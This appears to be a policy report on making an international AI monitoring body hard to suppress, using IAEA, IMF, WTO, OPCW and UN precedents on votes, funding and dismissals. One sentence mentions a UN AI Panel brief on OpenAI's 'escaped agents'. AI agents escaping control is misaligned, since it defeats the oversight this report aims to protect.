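Each of the 35 members of the IAEA's Board of Governors has one vote, and none has a veto. Under the IAEA Statute, most decisions need a simple majority of those voting. Abstentions don't count, according to the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, and only a few matters, such as the budget and the appointment of the director general, need a two-thirds majority.

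| | Members vote on | Staff may say without a vote |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | Quotas, treaty amendments and gold sales (85%); loan charges and suspension of a member's voting rights (70%); most other decisions, including loans (majority) | Forecasts, statements after country visits, and the staff's assessment of each economy |
| IAEA | The budget and the director general's appointment (two-thirds); whether a state is in non-compliance, referral to the Security Council, and release of the yearly safeguards statement (majority) | What inspectors found, whether they had access, and the yearly conclusion about each state's nuclear material |

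Russia and China have repeatedly lost votes on the IAEA's board. In June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare that Iran was not complying with its obligations, according to UN Geneva (2025). In June 2026 it voted 21 to 3 to tell Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium, with Russia, China and Niger against, as the Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026) reported. In September 2026 the same three opposed referring Iran to the UN Security Council, but the resolution passed by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Gulf News' *Move seen as symbolic as Russia, China poised to block new sanctions*. All three resolutions would have failed if the IAEA had required 85% of its board to vote in favour. Russia and China could not block the resolutions, but they can still veto sanctions in the Security Council.

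The secretariat didn't need those votes to tell governments what it knew. The Statute requires inspectors to report non-compliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board's standing rules also put the director general's reports on its agenda. In June 2025 Grossi said that inspectors could not determine whether Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful, and the Board then made the legal finding. In the invented AI case, the same division would let staff report that a developer had used at least 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, whatever the members thought, while governments would decide whether to declare a breach.

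Governments may be less evenhanded in judging non-compliance than staff are in reporting the facts. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated some plutonium years earlier. The director general called this a matter of serious concern, but the Board neither declared South Korea non-compliant nor referred it to the Security Council. The quantities were very small and South Korea cooperated, so the leniency may have been justified. But South Korea was also an American ally, and no vote tested whether the Board would have treated a less popular state the same way.

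The annual conclusions involve less discretion. The IAEA secretariat draws them itself, using standard wording that depends on the type of agreement a state has signed and on what inspectors found, as the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains. In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), for example, the secretariat concluded that all nuclear material in 69 states remained in peaceful activities. For 62 others with the same agreements, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared, because its evaluations were unfinished. The Board was asked only to "take note" of the report. However, distribution of the full report was restricted, and the Board had to authorise the release of the public summary.

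The IMF's Executive Board discusses the staff's report on each country, normally without taking a vote at the end. The chair, who is also head of the staff, issues a "summing up" of the directors' views. If directors disagree, the chair looks for a position that would have enough votes to pass. The IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* gives certain words fixed meanings. "A few" directors means two to four, "some" five or six, "many" ten to fifteen and "most" fifteen or more. "Directors" without a qualifier means that all or nearly all could accept the majority's view. The summing up doesn't name dissenters, and there is no qualifier for a single director. A country that objects to criticism of itself therefore can't remove it by refusing to agree, although its objection goes into the minutes.

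IMF staff have also tied some of their adjectives to numbers. They estimate how far a country's current account, broadly its trade balance plus income from abroad, is from the level that its economic circumstances and good policies would justify. On the IMF's published scale, a shortfall of 1–2% of GDP makes a country's external position "moderately weaker", one of 2–4% "weaker", and a larger one "substantially weaker". The IMF's *Mission Concluding Statement* (2026) on the United States, issued by staff in February, called the American position "moderately weaker". The Board's assessment, published in April (IMF, 2026), kept those words. A director who wanted a milder phrase would have had to dispute the estimate. Staff can still bias the estimate, but outsiders can check a number more easily than an adjective. The IMF's *2026 External Sector Report* (2026), published in July, named China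 and the United States as the main drivers of a rise in excess imbalances.

### Making suppression need the votes

Under a reverse majority, a report or decision stands unless a set majority votes to stop it. The table shows the smallest groups that could block a report under each rule, using the five members from the earlier example.

| Rule | Groups that can stop a report |
|---|---|
| 51 votes needed to adopt it | A with any other member; B and C with D or E |
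| 85 votes needed to adopt it | A alone; B alone; any two of C, D and E |
| 51 votes needed to stop it | A and B; A and C; A, D and E; B, C, D and E |
| 85 votes needed to stop it | A and B with two of C, D and E |

If stopping a report takes 85 votes, A and B can't do it with their combined 65 and would have to persuade two of the three small members. The Banzhaf figures are the same as when a report needs 85 votes to pass, since neither the weights nor the threshold has changed. But A can now use its veto to protect reports from suppression. A reverse majority of 51 offers much less protection, because A needs only B or C to stop a report.

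The best-known trial of this idea is at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments. Under the previous system, an expert panel's ruling took effect only if every member agreed, including the loser. The European Community used this rule to block two rulings against its restrictions on banana imports, in 1993 and 1994. When governments set up the WTO in 1995, they reversed the rule. A ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The Community lost another banana case in 1997 and could not block the result. Members have never used this "reverse consensus" to reject a ruling.

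The United States found a way around it through appointments. A losing government can appeal a WTO panel's ruling to a standing Appellate Body, and the ruling can't take effect while the appeal is pending. The Body needs at least three judges to hear a case, and appointing them requires the usual consent of every member. From 2017 the United States blocked all new appointments, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear a case. A losing government could then stop a ruling indefinitely by appealing it. The United States did this itself in January 2023, after panels had ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. Some members, including the EU and China, agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead, but the United States did not join them.

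The European Union's limits on government deficits were weak in a different way because enforcement needed the approval of national finance ministers. In November 2003 the ministers declined to adopt the European Commission's recommendations for tougher steps against France and Germany, which had both exceeded the limit. Since a 2011 reform, a fine that the Commission recommends for a country that uses the euro takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers, well over half, rejects it within ten days.

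The new rule faced its main test in 2016. In July, ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, so the Commission had to recommend a fine, normally 0.2% of GDP. It recommended zero, and ministers accepted. Two months earlier, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said it gave France leeway "because it is France". There were respectable economic reasons not to fine two countries recovering from a deep crisis. Still, the reverse majority made no difference, because the Commission chose leniency before ministers could vote.

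A reverse majority protects a report only once it exists, and only if no other step in the process needs unanimous consent. It may also increase the pressure on the report's writers, since governments that can no longer block it on the board have more reason to influence the draft. An AI monitor that used this rule would need equally strong protection for its drafting and appointments. It would also lack an advantage of the WTO, where every ruling has a winner that wants it to stand. On a council of the United States and China, such as Scher and colleagues propose, reverse consensus would let either country prevent the rejection of a report on the other, unless the two had agreed to reject reports on each other.

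### Influence without votes

The political scientist Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that voting rules describe how an organisation works in ordinary times. When a leading state's vital interests are at stake, it gets its way informally, for example through privileged access to managers and information. Weaker members tolerate this if it happens rarely, because they want the leading state to take part. In return, the leading state accepts fewer formal votes than it has the power to demand. If Stone is right, an AI monitor could have a well-designed voting rule and still give way to a leading state on the findings that matter most.

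Stone's main evidence concerns IMF loans. In a 2004 article, Stone used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to study what happened when governments broke their loan conditions. The IMF suspended lending for shorter periods if a country received more American aid or had other ties to rich patrons. A later study of loan conditions found that the United States intervened selectively, mostly when a country important to Washington was in enough trouble to ask for American help. Otherwise, IMF staff had considerable freedom.

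China's behaviour at the World Bank also fits this view. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese officials reportedly blocked publication of a Bank report that recommended reforms to state-owned firms, and pressed Bank officials to improve China's rating in a leading publication. China has a much smaller share of the Bank's votes than of the world economy, so it can't have relied on votes alone. Safeguards designed only to contain the largest shareholder would not have covered this case.

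This evidence has limits. Influence over loans may not carry over to monitoring reports, because a loan is something a powerful state can grant its friends, while a report mostly describes what somebody has done. Countries that receive American aid may also deserve gentler treatment for other reasons. Informal pressure leaves few records, so a researcher can use it to explain almost any outcome.

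Formal rules also have effects that informal power alone can't easily explain. The European Community had no less economic power in 1997 than in 1994, but it could no longer block a banana ruling. Cheng and colleagues found that the tone of IMF debt summaries became less biased after China gained votes, although the bias in the ratings did not clearly change. Informal influence also depends partly on formal positions, such as the IMF's second most senior post, which by custom has always gone to an American.

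Stone's theory is more worrying for an AI monitor than for the IMF. The IMF can follow its ordinary rules in most countries and bend them in a few, but an AI monitor would judge so few countries that it would face these exceptions much of the time.

### Whether leading powers need extra votes

Many people who think about international bodies believe weighted votes are necessary to have the leading powers as members at all. In a financial version of this argument, cited by Petróczy, Blomberg and Broz model the IMF as a kind of insurance in which rich countries pay to support poor ones. They show that rich countries are more willing to provide money if larger contributions bring more votes, because this gives them more control over how the IMF uses it.

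Countries that think they have too few votes can also set up their own institutions. The Congressional Research Service notes that China's dissatisfaction with its share at the IMF and the World Bank was widely seen as one reason it set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China control of their proposed AI treaty for a similar reason, since no agreement would work without both.

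The IAEA's founders had the same argument in 1956, which *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) recounts from the agency's archives. The draft reserved board seats for the leading suppliers of nuclear technology and material. Belgium, then a major uranium producer, claimed a seat "as a right accruing to them as producers". Developing countries objected, and India warned that a board dominated by a few industrial states would produce "a colonial situation". The compromise survives in a modified form. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in each region not represented among those ten. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects another 22 members for two years, and they can't immediately serve again. The leading nuclear states in effect have permanent seats, but each has only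 one vote.

The United States and the Soviet Union joined the IAEA without extra votes or a veto, but they arguably gave up little, because inspectors were mostly going to check other countries. The IAEA's safeguards report for 2019 covers only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. An AI monitor would have to ask its strongest members to accept equal votes on findings about themselves, which they have never done at the IAEA.

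The IMF may therefore be the more useful precedent. Its largest members accept an annual staff report on their own economies that no vote can stop, while keeping weighted votes on matters such as quotas and lending. An AI monitor could likewise give its largest members extra votes on the budget, training limits and penalties, but no vote on what inspectors report. That would meet the argument about money and much of the argument about control. It would not satisfy a government that objects mainly to embarrassment. Staff may also soften reports that nobody can vote down, as happened at the IMF before 2008.

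Founders should also expect the rules they agree on to last. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved enlarging the Board from 35 seats to 43. The change needs acceptance by two-thirds of all members, according to the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*, and has still not come into force. A voting rule that favours the leading powers would be even harder to change if those powers could veto amendments to it.

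### Renewal as a hidden vote

A government that can't block a report may be able to abolish the body that writes it. In 2009 the UN Security Council set up a Panel of Experts to monitor its sanctions on North Korea. The Panel's eight specialists investigated smuggling, arms sales and cyber theft, and reported to the Council twice a year. The Council had to renew the Panel's mandate about once a year, and any of the five permanent members could veto the renewal.

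On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on North Korea sanctions. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted for renewal and China abstained. The Panel had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions Russia had voted for. Russia said that the sanctions had become outdated and that it wanted the Council to review them. The Panel stopped work at the end of April.

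The sanctions had no expiry date, so Russia would have needed a new resolution to lift them, which the United States could have vetoed. The Panel had one, so Russia could end it by vetoing its renewal. The Council's rules therefore protected the prohibitions but not the people who reported breaches, which is the opposite of what a candid monitor would need.

In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, and its second, that October, covered North Korea's cyber operations. The team doesn't need the agreement of Russia or China, so it can describe their conduct bluntly, which the old Panel often could not do. In 2018 the Panel amended a report after Russia objected to passages about Russian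 breaches, and the United States then held up the amended version.

But the new team has no UN mandate, and its eleven members are the United States and its partners. The old Panel included Russian and Chinese experts, so a finding that got through its discussions was hard to dismiss as Western propaganda. Security Council resolutions also urged every state to give the Panel information, whereas the team depends largely on what its own members know and choose to share. The team's reports are franker about Russia than the Panel's were, but governments outside the group have less reason to trust them, and the team is unlikely to be as frank about one of its own members.

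The Security Council could have avoided this by giving the Panel a mandate that continued until the Council voted to end it. To end the mandate, Russia would then have needed nine votes and no veto from the other permanent members. The IAEA has similar protection because its Statute has no expiry date. The UN's AI Panel is not fully protected, because the General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference in 2027–28. No state has a veto there, but a government that disliked the AI Panel's findings could spend the preceding months gathering votes against it.

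## Contributions and the threat to withhold them

A government that cannot vote down a monitor's report or end its mandate can still withhold its contributions. In November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, the new head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), told her staff that the United States, its largest contributor, had not paid its full dues for the year. A quarter of the €83 million budget was missing, mostly for that reason. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that she said she would pause operations in December. The destruction of banned munitions in Syria might also have to stop.

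### Four kinds of income

The damage from withholding depends on where the money comes from. An assessed contribution is a payment that each member owes under an agreed scale. A voluntary contribution is a gift, and an earmarked contribution is a gift that the donor ties to a stated purpose. Some bodies also earn their own money from interest on loans or fees for services.

| Income | Who can cut it | How soon it hurts | What the cut costs them |
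|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed | Any member, by breaking its duty to pay | Within months, if the member is large | A growing debt and, at the IAEA and the UN, the loss of its vote after about two years of arrears |
| Voluntary, untied | The donor | When the current pledge ends | Some goodwill |
| Earmarked | The donor, one programme at a time | When the current grant ends | A programme the donor wanted |
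| Self-earned | Customers, by going elsewhere; the governing board, by changing fees or the budget | Usually over years | The service, or the effort of winning a board vote |

Nobody can force a government to pay its assessed contributions, even though they look like the safest funding on paper. At the IAEA, the only penalty is that a member more than two years in arrears loses its vote. This has been enough to deter long defaults, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, an article from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts. The penalty doesn't apply to a government that pays ten months late every year.

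The UN's rules rewarded late payers. If members owed $100 and paid $80, officials froze hiring and spent only $80. The rules then required the UN to return the "unspent" $20 to members, although it had never received the money. The General Assembly overhauled this rule in June 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026).

### The IAEA, the WHO and the IMF

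The IAEA's regular budget is funded by assessed contributions, on a scale derived from the UN's. The United States and China together owe 45%, and APLN reports that both increasingly pay late. If only those two didn't pay, an agency that spent evenly through the year would run out of money in the third week of July. In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August. According to the EU (2026), more than half of the agency's members had not yet paid, including some of those that owe the most. Commenting on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU put unpaid dues at €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's assessment.

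The IAEA also depends on "extrabudgetary" money, meaning voluntary payments outside the regular budget. The large Western contributors created much of this dependence. From the 1980s they insisted that UN bodies' budgets should not grow faster than inflation, and later that they should not grow at all in cash terms. The IAEA's work kept growing, so some of the same governments paid separately for the programmes they thought vital. The IAEA's budget for 2026–27 still lists activities that the regular budget doesn't fund. Choosing which activities to fund gives donors some control over priorities without a vote. An agency with a tight budget and a generous donor will look hardest where the donor wants it to, though each of its reports may still be accurate.

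The World Health Organization (WHO), which watches for disease outbreaks among many other tasks, has long relied mainly on voluntary contributions, most of them earmarked. In 2022 its members agreed to raise assessed contributions in steps until they cover half of its base budget. They should cover about a third of the $4.2 billion budget for 2026–27. The share has risen partly because members are paying more and partly because the WHO shrank its budget after the United States, its largest donor, announced in January 2025 that it would leave. The United States left a year later without paying about $260 million in dues. When it joined in 1948, it had promised to meet its obligations for the current financial year before any withdrawal. The WHO cut more than a fifth of its jobs.

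The IMF covers its running costs of about $1.5 billion a year mainly from interest and charges on its loans, and the rest from investments, so it doesn't need dues. In recent years it has earned far more than it spends. A member's quota is closer to a deposit than a fee. No government can leave the IMF short of operating money by missing a payment, although the Executive Board still approves the budget.

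### What the IMF's own income did not prevent

Secure funding does not by itself keep a monitor candid. The IMF paid its staff from its own earnings, yet they censored themselves about its largest members before the 2008 crisis.

The test is imperfect because the IMF's income was shrinking at the time. Large borrowers such as Brazil and Argentina repaid early, few others needed loans, and by 2007 the IMF expected growing deficits. In 2008 it cut about 380 jobs and decided to sell some of its gold to create an endowment. The sale needed American consent, which Congress gave in 2009, so the IMF needed Washington's approval for something important during part of the period when staff were writing mild reports on the United States. The evaluators did not stress this as a cause of the mild reports, but it means that the IMF was less secure than its income model suggests.

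Later evidence does not have this problem. The IMF had plenty of money in early 2026, when Collyns judged its statement on the United States too soft. The staff's other reasons for caution, such as their careers and the IMF's need for American votes, did not depend on who paid them.

The IMF's income also gave staff a new reason to be mild, because it came from some of the countries they assessed. This may help explain the gentler treatment of borrowers that Callaghan and Dreher et al. found. An AI monitor funded by fees for approving training runs would have a similar problem, since each refusal would cost it money.

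### What happened when funders stopped paying

A funder can also press a monitor to be harsher on somebody else. Around New Year 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency decided that the drug had come from contaminated food in a hotel kitchen, and cleared them. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which supervises the national agencies, did not appeal. When journalists revealed the case in April 2024, American officials accused WADA of favouring China. A retired Swiss prosecutor hired by WADA found no favouritism and thought the decision not to appeal was reasonable.

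The United States then withheld its 2024 dues of about $3.6 million, and later its 2025 dues. WADA stood by its decision. Its rules bar countries that have not paid from its executive committee, so American officials lost their place there. WADA could bear the loss of money because the United States provides only about 6 or 7% of its budget, while the International Olympic Committee provides half. Critics pointed out that China had given WADA nearly $2 million beyond its dues in earlier years, so outsiders had reason to wonder whether money from either side influenced it.

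WADA's refusal shows that it could resist a funder, but not that its original finding was right. If it had reversed the finding after the money stopped, nobody could have told whether it had corrected a mistake or given in. An AI monitor could easily face the same problem. If Washington withheld dues because it considered a report too gentle on a Chinese laboratory, any later criticism of that laboratory, however well founded, would look like a concession to Washington.

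The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, is a useful comparison because it relies on voluntary contributions. The United States was its largest donor, at about $2 million a year, until the first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017. Other governments filled much of the gap. In 2018 the IPCC published a stark report on the dangers of 1.5°C of warming, even though that administration did not want to hear such findings.

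The American withdrawals of 2025–26 have been much larger. Besides taking the United States out of the WHO, President Trump ordered the government in January 2026 to quit 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. Members owed the UN $1.586 billion on 1 December 2025, according to IISD, which reports on UN negotiations. The UN's budget for 2026 abolished 2,900 posts, and the American delegate praised it as leaner. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reported that Guterres had warned of "imminent financial collapse". In July, officials expected the money to run out by the end of August, according to *UN risks going broke by August end* (Louis, 2026). The United States paid part of its debt in September, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026).

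There is no public evidence that any of this changed a finding. The WHO is the most likely case, because Trump had accused it of being too soft on China over the origins of Covid-19. In June 2025, five months after the United States announced its departure, a WHO expert group said that it could not rule out a laboratory accident and that China had not supplied the information the group needed. But the WHO's director general had already said in 2021 that all hypotheses remained open, so the American departure does not explain the finding.

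The arrears also do not follow a pattern that a monitor could respond to. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) says that two weapons-control agencies faced limits on their funding even though the State Department had identified both as directly advancing American security. Officials who can't tell which finding would bring the money back have little reason to change any. In their APLN article, Carlson and Tilemann nonetheless call the delays by the United States and China "bullying behaviour" that could unduly influence the IAEA's programmes. Tilemann was chief of staff to two of the agency's directors general. They worry about the agency's priorities, which are easier to shift than its conclusions.

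The closest thing to proof that candor requires secure money is the World Bank case, in which staff altered China's data while the Bank was asking its members, including China, for new capital. The WADA and IPCC cases suggest it doesn't, but both bodies lost sums that they could do without or replace. No monitor has yet had to write a damaging report about a state that supplied most of its income and was ready to stop paying. Monitors can also be gentle for reasons other than money. In January 2020, WHO leaders praised China in public while complaining in private that it was withholding data, as the Associated Press later reported. China paid the WHO far less than the United States did, but it controlled the evidence.

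The case for secure funding is stronger for gathering evidence. If the monitor in the invented AI case couldn't afford to visit the site, its inspectors would have to write that they could not determine what happened, which would be candid but useless. A large payer can therefore weaken a finding by withholding money, even if it doesn't dispute the finding or intend to weaken it.

### Who pays for the UN's AI Panel

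The Panel's founding text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), gives it no budget of its own. It asks the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources", and in 2026 the UN was cutting thousands of posts. It also encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". Negotiators added the requirement to publish gifts during the summer of 2025, as a draft from that June (UN, 2025) had invited the same donors without it.

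The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. It thanks them for "financial and in-kind contributions" without which the Panel could not have done its work. It doesn't state how much each gave, how much was cash, or whether they attached conditions. The United Nations' *FAQ* cites members' disclosures of interests to explain the Panel's independence, and does not mention donors.

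None of the three governments is home to the companies that dominate the Panel's subject, which is reassuring. The Omidyar money is more awkward, because Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a disclosure in The Guardian quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in September 2026, after the British news site investigated the Panel's links to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Panel's criticism of developers, and its September brief on OpenAI's escaped agents, suggest that the money has not made it timid. But a donor could also influence which subjects the Panel takes up, and readers can't check that without knowing the conditions attached to the money.

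Tucker and colleagues stress that the missing figures are not evidence of capture. They want the Panel and the UN to publish amounts and conditions, and they want the money pooled or ring-fenced so that no government's gift is tied to a particular output. They also want a firewall between the scientists and the Panel's secretariat, which sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office has its own policy agenda, and two of its staff handle the Panel's fundraising and logistics. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted to give it this role, and UN offices compete for shrinking donor money and lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates. A partial firewall already exists, because the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration.

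Tech Policy Press, which published the critique of Omidyar's influence, disclosed beneath the article that it also receives Omidyar money. The disclosure let readers judge the connection for themselves, which they can't yet do for the Panel.

### Pooled money and long commitments

Once Germany's and Omidyar's contributions are pooled, neither donor can cut off funding for one study without cutting it off for the rest. But pooling does not help if one donor supplies most of the money, and some donors give less when they can't choose how it is spent.

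Multi-year commitments slow down funding cuts. A five-year pledge could outlast a quarrel over a single report if the donor honours it, but governments usually need their legislatures to approve the money each year. The United States did not pay the OPCW in full even though it was legally obliged to, so a pledge would hardly have bound it more tightly. Private donors can do better by paying the whole sum at the start. Meta did something like this for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts. It put $130 million for six years into a trust that it can't revoke, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, but the Board still relies on Meta to refill the trust.

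### Losing the largest payer

A cap limits the share of the budget any one member may provide, and a reserve keeps the monitor running for a while after a member stops paying. Suppose an AI monitor spends $100 million a year and members pay in proportion to their known AI computing power. On the Panel's figures, the United States would owe $75 million, China $15 million and all other members together $10 million. With a 25% cap, the United States and China would owe $25 million each and the others $50 million in total. Suppose also that the monitor has a year's spending in reserve, and that the United States then stops paying while the others continue.

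| | No cap | 25% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Income left | $25 million | $75 million |
| Immediate cut if there is no reserve | 75% | 25% |
| Time at full strength with the reserve | 16 months | 4 years |
| The same, if China stops paying too | 13 months | 2 years |

With neither the reserve nor the cap, the monitor would shut down most of its work immediately. The reserve alone would last less than a year and a half, too short to outlast a hostile government. The cap alone would leave the monitor where the OPCW was in November 2026, with a quarter of its budget missing and its operations about to pause. With both, it could work at full strength for four years, the length of an American presidential term.

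The other members would pay for this protection through a fivefold rise in their dues, from $10 million to $50 million, and somebody would also have to fill the reserve. If members paid a 10% surcharge for ten years, the reserve would hold $30 million after three. That would replace a capped US contribution for 14 months, or an uncapped one for 5. A monitor is therefore most exposed in its first years, when its reputation is also weakest. Its founders could avoid this by filling the reserve before the first inspection and ensuring that governments can't reclaim it as unspent money.

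Large payers tend to like caps, which lower their bills. In 1946 the United States paid about 40% of the UN's regular budget. The maximum share has since come down in steps to 22%. The last reduction, in 2000, came after Congress passed a law making payment of American arrears conditional on it. A payer that owes less also has a weaker claim to extra votes. But a cap on each member doesn't prevent two of them from providing nearly half the money, as the United States and China do at the IAEA.

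### An endowment or a levy on developers

An endowment would remove the need for annual contributions. A monitor that spent 4% of its endowment each year would need $2.5 billion to support a budget of $100 million. The IMF could set aside more than that because it owned gold that had risen in value for decades. An AI monitor would have to ask for the money, and the governments and companies rich enough to give it would be the ones it was about to judge. However, they could set conditions only once, before the monitor had any findings they might dislike. A monitor that never had to ask for money could also become complacent, with less reason to answer fair criticism.

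A levy would legally require AI companies to pay. Kalkar and colleagues propose one to fund the private organisations that may soon verify AI systems in the United States, where developers now often choose, and sometimes pay, their own evaluators. They compare this arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. In their scheme, companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, scaled to the amount of work their systems require. A separate administrator, which neither companies nor evaluators could help govern, would choose and pay the evaluators. Payment would depend on completing agreed steps, never on the result, so evaluators would not earn more for finding more failures.

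They would also keep a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto its use. An international monitor would benefit from such a reserve too. In the invented case, if the developer disputed the estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, the monitor would need money at once for a second team to check it.

The levy is harder to set up between countries, because an international body can't tax anyone. The closest precedent is a set of treaty funds that compensate victims of oil spills from tankers. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay the main fund directly, and their governments report the quantities. An AI treaty could bill developers by the computing power they use and require governments to report it. But thousands of ships and many importers share the cost of oil spills, while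 perhaps a dozen firms, most of them American, would pay the AI levy. A 25% cap on each firm's contribution would not stop the United States from pulling all the American firms out together.

Even a domestic levy depends on the legislature that created it. Kalkar and colleagues draw most on the model of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American companies and is funded by fees that companies must pay by law. A government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its budget. The fees have insulated the board from individual companies that dislike its inspections, but in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the Commission. The board survived because the Senate's rules kept the provision out of the final law.

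## Choosing and removing the head, the staff and the experts

Withholding money hurts a whole organisation, including the parts the payer values. Replacing one person is more precise and does the payer less harm. The United States tried this in 2002 at the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, which was short of American dues in 2026.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in May 1997. Three years later the member states renewed his term by acclamation, a year early, extending it to May 2005. On 28 February 2002 the American representative to the OPCW gave him a list of criticisms and asked him to resign, but he did not.

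On 21 March the United States put a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing board. Seventeen members voted for it, five against, and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the votes of two-thirds of all Council members. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference, in which every member state has a vote. On 22 April the Conference ended Bustani's appointment with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions.

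Support for removing Bustani was only a little higher in the Conference than in the Council, at 49% of participating governments compared with 43%. But the Conference counts only votes for and against towards its two-thirds majority, so the abstentions that had saved him in March did not help him in April.

The US State Department accused José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and destroying staff morale. The Conference's decision to remove him mentioned none of this and cited only a "lack of confidence". Bustani has said that Washington's real motive was Iraq. He was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was preparing its case for war. American officials denied that Iraq was the motive. Some complaints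 about his management may have been sincere, since the OPCW later said that several members already had doubts in 2000 and had reappointed him because there was no other candidate.

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that its head was not a staff member, and that the decision was political and so beyond review. The judges rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. They reasoned that if governments could dismiss a head at will, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Early removal might be justified for grave misconduct, but only after a hearing before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not had.

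The Tribunal set the dismissal aside. It awarded him his pay up to May 2005, minus what he had already received, and €50,000 for moral injury. He had asked for €1 million, which he planned to give to the OPCW's aid programme for developing countries. The ruling also established that a court can review a decision by an organisation's highest political body to remove its head, which gave later heads more protection.

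The ruling helped the OPCW much less. It came almost 15 months after Bustani's dismissal, when his successor, the Argentine diplomat Rogelio Pfirter, had been in office for a year, and Bustani did not ask for his job back. The OPCW paid the damages, so the American share came to about a fifth of three years' salary, and a government that wants a head removed could use the judgment to estimate what it would cost. Because the judges had already found the dismissal unlawful, they did not need to decide whether the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if Bustani stayed, as he alleged.

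*Casenote*, a legal commentary on the case, notes that a head is both an employee and something more. Governments can fairly argue that they need to trust someone who negotiates with them every week, and that three years is a long time to wait for a new appointment. But at an AI monitor, the first governments to lose confidence in the head would probably be those it had criticised. Founders could write the right of appeal into the head's contract, as UNESCO did in 1999. They could also provide that no dismissal takes effect until an independent panel has heard the case, which would have kept Bustani in office during the months that mattered.

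### Why ElBaradei survived

Mohamed ElBaradei, who had run the IAEA since 1997, wanted a third four-year term starting at the end of 2005. The United States objected that heads of UN bodies should serve only two terms. American officials also thought he was too soft on Iran, and the IAEA's findings on Iraq had undercut their case for war. John Bolton, the State Department official who had led the campaign against Bustani, also led the one against ElBaradei. In December 2004 *The Washington Post* reported that American officials were searching intercepts of ElBaradei's calls with Iranian diplomats for material to use against him.

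No government put forward a rival. In June 2005 Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, met ElBaradei, and four days later the Board of Governors reappointed him by consensus. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

ElBaradei was formally more vulnerable than Bustani. Appointing a director general takes two-thirds of the IAEA's Board, so 12 of its 35 members could have blocked him, whereas Bustani's opponents needed two-thirds of the votes cast to remove him. But the politics had changed. Nobody had found the weapons that the United States had gone to war over, and ElBaradei was famous for having doubted that they existed. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and had little reason to want a fight over the inspectorate. Bustani, by contrast, was little known outside The Hague, and governments that depended on American goodwill could abstain without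 attracting attention.

Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, but one difference between them suggests a rule. ElBaradei's opponents had to find a replacement whom others would support, while Bustani's could vote to remove him first and choose a successor later. The German parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote. The same rule would make the head of a monitoring body harder to remove, although a determined majority could still install somebody milder.

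### Appointment by custom and the wish for another term

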